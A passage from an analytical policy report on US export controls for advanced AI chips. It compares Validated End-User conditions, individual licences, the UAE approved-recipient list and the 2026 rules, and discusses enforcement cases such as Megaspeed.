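It is less clear whether the operator would still have had to follow its grant letter after revocation. The conditions applied for as long as the holder used the authorization, and a company arguably stops using an authorization when BIS revokes it. Paragraph (h) ended some conditions when an item no longer needed a licence, but it did not mention revocation, which suggests that conditions on delivered chips would have continued. If the conditions had ended, BIS would have freed the operator from its access ban while leaving it with thousands of chips. BIS could have avoided this risk by suspending new deliveries and leaving the rest of the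 authorization in force, or by stating in each letter that the conditions survive revocation.

Another rule, General Prohibition 10, could make the chips harder to use. It bars people from selling, using, servicing or otherwise dealing with an item if they know of a violation connected with it. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) explains that the rule applies to companies inside and outside the United States. In May 2025, BIS relied on it to warn companies everywhere against using certain Huawei AI chips, which BIS believed Huawei had probably developed or produced in violation of US controls.

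In the Omani case, a manufacturer that knows about the breach may have to refuse to repair the 500 chips or update their software. Read literally, the prohibition could also stop a hospital that had heard about the engineers from renting the chips. BIS can permit these activities, and probably would for an operator that had disclosed the breach. Without permission, the operator would gradually lose capacity as chips failed.

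### The removals of 2024 and 2025

BIS removed six companies' operations from the VEU list in December 2024 and December 2025. All six companies were General VEU holders in China, and BIS did not publicly accuse any of them of breaking a condition.

The companies removed in December 2024 were CSMC and HHGrace, which make chips, and AMEC, which makes chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no reason for the removals beyond the committee's decision, but noted that AMEC had also asked to leave. In the same rule, BIS added 140 companies and other organizations to the Entity List as part of a wider effort to restrict China's production of advanced chips, but it did not add any of the three former VEU holders. It probably would have if it had caught them diverting American equipment to the Chinese military.

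On 29 August 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was removing Validated End-User status from Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese operations and from Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), a plant that Intel had by then sold to SK hynix. The rule again contained no allegation and no reason, but in a press release BIS called the status a loophole that put American chipmakers at a disadvantage, because no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. BIS also said it would license the former holders to keep their existing plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

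The removal took effect on 31 December 2025, four months after BIS announced it. BIS expected it to add 1,000 licence applications a year and 495 hours of work, or about half an hour per application. That estimate covers completing the form but not waiting for an answer. Reuters reported at the end of December that the US government had given Samsung and SK hynix annual approvals to bring chipmaking equipment into their Chinese plants during 2026. The companies could keep operating, but they would have to renew these approvals, whereas their previous status had been open-ended.

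BIS does not appear to have published a penalty for breaking a VEU condition since it created the status in 2007. This is only weak evidence that holders complied, because the conditions were secret and BIS could have dealt with a breach by quietly rewriting the letter. Even a large penalty for another violation did not necessarily end the status. Applied Materials' Chinese sites were still on the VEU list in May 2026, three months after the company's settlement.

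These removals give companies less reason to spend money on meeting their conditions, since they may lose the status anyway if a new administration dislikes the program. In November 2026, for example, BIS abolished Data Center VEU status without alleging any violations, although no company held it.

Complying with the conditions does not guarantee that a company will keep its status, but it probably improves the company's chances of getting a licence after removal. Samsung and SK hynix got four months' notice and then annual approvals. A company that BIS had caught supplying a listed customer could have expected immediate suspension and licence refusals.

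### Whether the threat deters

The argument that sanctions deter breaches assumes that BIS has a reasonable chance of finding a breach, that the operator believes BIS will then act, and that the chips the operator would lose are worth more than what it would gain by breaking the condition.

As a rough calculation, sanctions deter a profit-seeking operator if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance that BIS finds the breach and cuts off supply, L is the profit the operator would lose without future chips, and G is the gain from the breach. Suppose a listed company offers to rent 700 H100s at $1 per chip-hour above the normal price. Over a year, the operator gains

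700 × 8,760 hours × $1 ≈ $6.1 million.

If a company expects $80 million in profit from future chips and there is a 10% chance that BIS will cut it off, its expected loss is $8 million, so it should refuse the offer.

Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the US government will end the operator's supply for policy reasons, whatever the operator does. Half the time, BIS would then have no future supply to take away, so the expected loss from the breach falls to $4 million and the offer becomes profitable. With these figures, a policy risk of about 23% is enough to make it profitable. Real decisions are more complicated, since a policy change may leave the company with licences, and managers also fear prison and disgrace. But the example shows how BIS can weaken its own conditions by making the status unreliable.

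#### Whether BIS finds breaches and acts on them

US authorities catch some people who divert chips. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department in November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) reported charges against 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. The departments also reported an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. They did not publish the figures behind this comparison, and one settlement the size of Applied Materials' could account for much of the increase.

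In December 2025, prosecutors described a scheme to send H100 and H200 chips to China. PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* reports that the smugglers allegedly replaced the chips' labels with those of a fake company and described them in shipping papers as generic computer parts. One defendant faced up to 20 years in prison and two others up to 10. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had already pleaded guilty, but the accusations against the other two defendants were still unproven.

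At about the same time, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, subject to a 25% fee. The smuggling was still illegal, but a company deciding whether to obey a costly restriction might reasonably wonder how long it would last.

Such cases are weak evidence of how often BIS would have caught a VEU holder, because nobody knows how many smugglers escaped or how many people the threat of prison deterred. The accused also differ from an approved data center. A shell company can close after one shipment and reopen under another name, while a VEU holder has a building, a public listing and officials who know its owners. A VEU holder should therefore be easier to deter than a smuggler, if its managers believe that BIS will act.

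#### The case of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI chips, shows how slow the response can be. It emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In October 2025, the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and alleged that it had made them available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China.

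Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that Nvidia's own review in December 2025 found no evidence of diversion, and that Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia had an interest in clearing Megaspeed, which had become its largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

The Department of Justice has confirmed the main dates of the investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Neither department announced charges.

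BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November 2026, about 17 months after the visit. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is enough for a listing but is not a finding that diversion took place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to press reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue every legal option.

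Shipments may have continued during those 17 months. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia responded that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship. If both accounts are accurate, a company under investigation for diversion could still get advanced chips with the government's consent.

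The delay may have innocent explanations. Investigators may avoid a public listing so that a suspect does not destroy evidence, and BIS may have needed time to gather facts to justify one. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of holding back restrictions despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and that a Republican senator had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days.

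The wider record of the Entity List partly supports the critics. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) counts 143 additions in March, September and October 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. The pause followed the US-China trade truce of November 2025. In the spring of 2026, a data center operator would have had good reason to think that BIS was reluctant to list anyone, regardless of what it knew.

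Experts also disagree about how much the Megaspeed listing changed. BIS did not apply the Footnote 4 designation, which would have extended the listing to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing therefore has almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. BIS rejects this, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that the listing creates a presumption that Megaspeed's licence applications will be denied. BIS has the better argument on advanced chips, but neither the listing nor the separate rule may cover less powerful chips made abroad.

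Nvidia acted faster than the government, at least formally. A supplier can cut off a customer without public notice or listing, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). For an operator that depends on Nvidia, this may be a more immediate threat than action by BIS. But a supplier loses revenue when it refuses a customer, and the reported shipments to Speedmatrix suggest that a ban on one company may not stop deliveries to its subsidiaries.

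#### Whether future chips are worth more than the gain

AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a data center that cannot buy the next generation will fall behind within a few years. BIS therefore has considerable power over an operator with many kinds of customers. A Gulf cloud company that serves banks, hospitals and government offices would be foolish to risk its chip supply to serve one listed customer.

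The threat of losing its chips may have less effect on a company that relies on restricted customers. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba lent money to Megaspeed through subsidiaries in 2024 and remained its largest customer. Renting chips to Alibaba was not necessarily illegal at the time, and the reported loan does not prove that any chips went to China. But a company in that position could not survive without its Chinese business, so obeying a condition to give it up might hurt the company as much as losing its supply of chips. The End-User Review Committee would find it much easier to refuse such an applicant at the start than to control it with threats later.

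## The same requirements in licences and approved lists

With Data Center VEU gone, an overseas data center can get advanced AI chips in three ways: its supplier obtains an individual licence, BIS puts the data center's owner on a published list of approved companies, or the general rules allow the shipment without permission. BIS can attach much the same requirement to any of them, but the legal form determines who must comply and what BIS can do after the chips arrive.

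### What the legal form changes

| Instrument | Who is bound | What the public can see | What BIS can do after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEU letter | The operator, directly | The holder, its sites and the items, but not the conditions | Enforce the conditions and stop all later deliveries |
| Individual licence | The licensee, usually the exporter, and any buyer that the conditions name | Usually only what Commerce or the company announces | Enforce the conditions, stop the rest of the order and refuse the next licence |
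| Approved list | The listed company, but only by the general rules if the list sets no terms | The company and what it may receive | Take the company off the list |
| Rule for all exporters | Every supplier, and sometimes the operator | The full text | Penalize violations and require permission for a new use |

Under a licence, the exporter is responsible for the conditions unless BIS directs one at another party, and BIS can require the exporter to get the buyer's written acknowledgement. If an operator in Oman gives access to someone it should have excluded, BIS can most easily act against the American exporter, which may have done nothing wrong except trust its customer.

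A licence covers a set quantity and normally expires after four years, so a buyer that wants to expand has to apply again. BIS can then look at how the buyer behaved with the last shipment, an advantage that VEU status lacked.

BIS can quickly change the terms of either a licence or a regulation. It can revise or revoke a licence without notice, and its November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, according to the dates Morrison Foerster gives. Disagreement inside the government probably causes more delay than procedure. BIS announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

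### Microsoft's licences for the UAE

Microsoft runs data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where it works with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company in which it invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Unusually, Microsoft is therefore both the exporter and the operator. The conditions bind Microsoft, which controls who can enter the data centers and who can log in, and which does most of its business in the United States.

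In December 2024, Axios reported that the US government had approved the export of AI chips to a Microsoft-run site in the UAE. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel "from nations under U.S. arms embargoes" or on the Entity List. The restrictions covered people located in China, the Chinese government, and anyone working for an organization headquartered in China.

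These terms resemble the VEU examples of October 2024 but go further, because they would exclude employees of any Chinese company, listed or not. Their effect on a Chinese citizen who lives in Abu Dhabi and works for Microsoft is less clear. If the licence restricts access by nationality, she would be excluded because she comes "from" an embargoed country. Under the more detailed description, she would be allowed in because she is not in China and does not work for a Chinese organization. The press accounts do not show which wording the licence uses.

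In November 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that licences from the Biden administration had let the company accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, through a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. He said the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025, in the form of GB300s.

The A100 dates from 2020, so these equivalents sound larger than the shipments they describe. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992. If Microsoft converted by TPP, which it did not specify, the September approval comes to

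60,400 × 4,992 ≈ 302 million TPP,

or roughly 5,000 to 6,000 of the processors in a GB300 system.

Smith credited the approvals to Microsoft's work on meeting strict cybersecurity and national security conditions. He described these only in general terms and did not say how often Microsoft reports to BIS or whether US officials may inspect the site. Microsoft and G42 had also signed a binding agreement in 2024 that gave both governments assurances about security and responsible use. In that agreement the companies made the promises, whereas under the VEU rules the host government gave the assurance.

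### G42 and Humain

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had authorized exports to two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain (an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund). Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Commerce identified as GB300s. The approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

The figure of 35,000 could refer to processors or modules. In Nvidia's large server racks, a GB300 module combines two Blackwell processors with a general-purpose one, so 35,000 modules would contain 70,000 AI processors. Commerce wrote "chips", which more naturally means 35,000 processors. Even on that reading, each company could receive six or seven times as much computing power as Microsoft's September licences seem to have allowed.

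The announcement did not set out the security standard, the people the companies must exclude, the dates of the reports or any right of inspection, so an outsider can't use it to judge whether either company is complying. G42 has described a compliance framework called the Regulated Technology Environment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds that certain UAE companies built such frameworks to meet the physical security, cybersecurity and diversion requirements attached to earlier US authorizations.

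A licence for a fixed quantity can leave BIS with a lot of leverage over a buyer that wants more chips. Humain, for example, said in the same week that it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia processors in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years. The approved 35,000 are less than 6% of that, so Humain has good reason to satisfy BIS on the first batch. BIS had similar leverage over G42 but gave most of it up eight months later.

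The approvals for the UAE also came with an economic condition that was not in the VEU rules. Under a framework the two governments signed in May 2025, the UAE would match investments in its own AI infrastructure with investments in American infrastructure. *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring on Mondaq, describes chip approvals as subject to the UAE's reaffirmed commitment to do so. Investing in American data centers gives the investor more to lose in the United States, but it does not make data centers in the UAE more secure.

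### H200-class chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's most detailed published licence terms are in its January 2026 rule on sales to China and Macau. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The newer B200 exceeds both limits.

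An exporter still needs a licence. BIS reviews the application case by case if the exporter provides a set of certifications, and otherwise applies a presumption of denial.

#### Screening remote users

The exporter must certify that military users and Entity List parties will not get remote access to the chips. It must also obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's customer checks and send it to BIS with an account of the buyer's physical security. BIS set no minimum standard for that security, as was the case for VEU applications in October 2024.

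If the buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter must also list the intended remote users located or headquartered in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Officials can check the list for names they recognize. Being Chinese does not disqualify a user, since the buyer is also Chinese. The list may be hard to obtain, because China's Data Security Law requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies.

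Another certification covers the models that cloud customers train on the chips. The exporter must certify that neither the buyer nor those customers will transfer the weights to any end user that the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Under a literal reading, a developer that trained a model on rented H200s would need BIS's permission to publish it, since undisclosed end users would be able to download it. BIS may well have intended this, because a published model is also available to the Chinese military. But an American chipmaker that makes this certification has no practical way to stop a Chinese startup from publishing the weights.

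#### Testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal. It can test a sample if it picks the sample itself.

The test detects when an exporter ships a more powerful chip than BIS approved, but it does not control where the chips go next or who uses them. It also forces chips made in Taiwan to pass through the United States on their way to China, because shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial.

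#### The 50 percent limit

The total computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's first US sales to the date of the application. If American customers have received 1,000,000 H200s, up to 500,000 may go to China and Macau. If they receive another 200,000, the limit rises by 100,000.

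Exporters must also certify that the Chinese orders will not delay chips for American customers or take up factory capacity needed for American orders. These terms protect the US lead in computing power. They are a poor guide to how much computing power is safe to send, because the limit on exports to China rises with a product's US sales, regardless of how Chinese buyers use it.

Half a million H200s have an aggregate TPP of about 7.9 billion, some 660 times the cap on renting in the November 2026 rule. BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case, so neither number is a ban. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese company's own data center in Singapore was in a worse position than its data center in Shanghai.

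BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considered appropriate. The certifications do not include the buyer's consent to inspections, so visits depend on the arrangements with China's Ministry of Commerce that caused much trouble for General VEU.

### The UAE's approved list

In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a more favorable country group and created a list of approved recipients there. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 10 July, four days before its formal publication. It lets suppliers ship advanced AI chips without a licence if the company taking delivery and all the end users are on the list.

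The list has three groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, with approval for 270 days;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor. Morgan Lewis points out that this promise appears only in the explanatory part of the rule, so suppliers to MGX still need a licence.

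#### No security, reporting or inspection terms for chips

For AI chips, the listing sets no limit on quantity and no conditions on security, staff, reports or inspection. In November 2025, G42 could buy 35,000 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. By July 2026, it could receive any number under the published rule, which did not repeat those requirements.

The list is also less specific than the VEU list about where the chips may go. In the VEU list, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) identified each approved facility. The address column for G42 and Core42 contains the word "reserved". A note lets approved companies receive goods at any of their UAE addresses, but it mentions only goods shipped under Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception that neither company may use. BIS presumably meant the note to cover chips too.

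The American companies can use STA, for instance to import thermal cameras for guarding a data center. The exception requires certification, notification and recordkeeping, so a supplier has to meet more conditions to send Microsoft a security camera under STA than to send it chips under the list.

BIS did not say in the July rule whether the conditions still apply to chips that G42 had already received. VEU holders no longer had to meet item-specific conditions once an item stopped needing a licence. If licence conditions work the same way, the rule may have ended some of the terms that Commerce announced eight months earlier, unless the licences provided otherwise.

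BIS also did not explain whether a company that rents chips from a cloud provider counts as an "end user" that must be on the list. Its older position, that a cloud customer receives no goods, suggests that such a company does not count. If it did, the list would be nearly useless to cloud providers, which could install licence-free chips only to serve the government and other companies on the list.

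#### Joining the list

Other companies in the UAE can ask to join by requesting an advisory opinion, the same procedure that VEU applicants used. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, each of which could block a VEU application, have no formal role.

Before listing a company, BIS considers US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance capabilities and record. It published no equivalent of the long questionnaire for VEU applicants, and National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined". A careful applicant would probably describe its security, ownership and customer checks anyway. Morgan Lewis expects the frameworks that UAE companies built for earlier approvals to shape what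 officials look for. BIS may therefore examine a company's security before listing it, but that review does not oblige the company to keep its security measures in place afterwards.

#### What G42 and Core42 must do by April 2027

G42 and Core42's approval ends on 6 April 2027. According to the explanatory part of the rule, they must become US companies by then or apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define what becoming a US company means. G42 could register a new parent company in Delaware within days while keeping its managers, owners and data centers in Abu Dhabi. Moving its headquarters would be a much bigger change, and selling control to American investors would be bigger still.

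The choice of definition affects enforcement. If G42 only had to register, BIS would gain a legal entity it could sue, but perhaps one with few assets. If G42 had to move its headquarters and senior staff, the threat of fines or prosecution would be a far stronger deterrent.

The text of the regulation is stricter than the explanation. It says the approval expires automatically "absent subsequent notice by BIS" and makes no exception for a company that has become American. Covington, a law firm, reads the two passages together and describes the approvals as expiring unless the companies become American. Given the regulation's wording, G42 would be wise to get written confirmation even after becoming American.

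The companies should also apply early, because BIS has 30 days to decide and five more to notify the applicant. A request made after 2 March 2027 might not get an answer before the approval ends on 6 April. The approval has no quantity limit, and chips that arrive by that date stay in the UAE whatever BIS decides, so both companies have a reason to take delivery of as many as they can before then.

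#### The list after November 2026

The November 2026 rule keeps the list. The ordinary licence requirement for AI chips had stopped applying to the UAE when it left the old country group, so in July BIS relied on the worldwide requirement in the otherwise unenforced Diffusion Rule. When BIS rescinded that rule in November, it had to write a new licence requirement for the UAE to make the list work.

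Suppliers therefore still need a licence for UAE recipients that are not on the list, but The Legal 500 reports that BIS now presumes approval. The April deadline is less of a threat to G42 as a result, because if its listing lapses, its suppliers can apply for licences that BIS expects to grant. This might also help BIS, which could put security and reporting terms back into those licences.

Part 744 of the EAR, including the cap in section 744.24, still applies to companies on the list. Core42 can receive 100,000 chips without a licence, but it needs permission to rent Chinese companies more computing power than the cap allows. A supplier also needs a licence if it knows that a listed company will use the chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence.

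### American companies in five other countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose a different arrangement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Since November, advanced AI chips sent to any of the five have needed a licence. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month.

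According to National Law Review, the reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date. They are due on the first business day of the following month. VEU reports would have been less frequent but would also have covered the data center's customers.

A supplier that sends chips to Microsoft in Malaysia must therefore report them every month, while the UAE list does not require monthly reports for chips sent to Microsoft in Abu Dhabi. Neither exemption requires the data center to admit inspectors or meet a security standard.

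### Lighter terms for trusted partners

BIS justified treating the UAE better by noting that the country is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, has its own export controls and works with a BIS export control officer stationed there. In the rule, BIS also cited the UAE's help against Iran, including during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, adds that the change creates revenue opportunities for American technology companies.

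The practical case for lighter terms is stronger than this list suggests. BIS has few inspectors, and reviewing Microsoft's paperwork takes time they could spend on a new cloud company with unknown owners. Large American companies already have compliance departments, and BIS can fine them without asking a foreign court for help. A company like G42 that spent heavily on a compliance framework and still had to wait months for each licence might also consider Chinese chips.

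Paperwork savings are a weaker argument, because BIS expected the July rule to remove about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950. Companies gain mainly certainty and speed, which BIS could also have provided by approving licences quickly and keeping their conditions.

Critics can answer that a reliable ally may still have careless companies. Officials can learn little from the UAE's help against Iran about whether a data center in Abu Dhabi checks who is behind a Singaporean tenant. In January 2024, the chairman of the House committee on China, Mike Gallagher, asked Commerce to consider restricting G42 over alleged links to Huawei and other Chinese firms. G42 denied the allegations and said it was removing Chinese equipment. The company may have changed completely since then, but BIS would find that out through regular reports and visits.

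BIS described the UAE as a critical logistics hub and acknowledged that illicit procurement networks could try to exploit both its shipping connections and its new status. A few crates of chips are easy to miss among the many legitimate shipments that pass through a hub.

American ownership protects well against only some risks. Microsoft is unlikely to sell its servers to a smuggler, but a shell company can deceive it as easily as any other cloud provider. BIS seems to agree, since it exempted American companies from the new licence requirement for the five countries but not from the cap on serving Chinese customers.

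I think BIS was right to drop shipment-by-shipment approval for the most trusted companies, but it should have kept reporting and inspection. Reports and an occasional visit are a small burden for an honest operator, and they let BIS check whether its trust is still justified. BIS already collects monthly reports on American companies' chips in Malaysia, so it could ask for the same in the UAE. The best time to add such terms for G42 and Core42 is before April 2027, while both companies need a decision from BIS.

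### The five VEU examples compared

The table compares the newer instruments with the five example conditions of October 2024. "Not announced" means that the public statements described above omit the term, although the licence may contain it. The entries for Microsoft's access bans are based on press reports. "Absent" means that the instrument itself does not contain the term, but the cap in section 744.24 still applies to companies on the UAE list.

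| VEU example condition | Microsoft's UAE licences | G42 and Humain licences, 2025 | H200 rule, January 2026 | UAE list, July 2026 | Section 744.24, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and logical security | Required | Required, details not announced | Physical security description required, no set standard | Absent | Absent |
| No access for people working for entities or countries of concern | Required | Not announced | Required only for remote access by military users | Absent | Absent |
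| No access for people working for Entity List parties | Required | Not announced | Required for remote access by the listed parties | Absent | Absent |
| On-site inspection by US officials | Not announced | Not announced | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Limit on computing power for restricted parties | Not announced | Not announced | Absent, but total sales to China are limited | Absent | Required: a licence above 12 million TPP |
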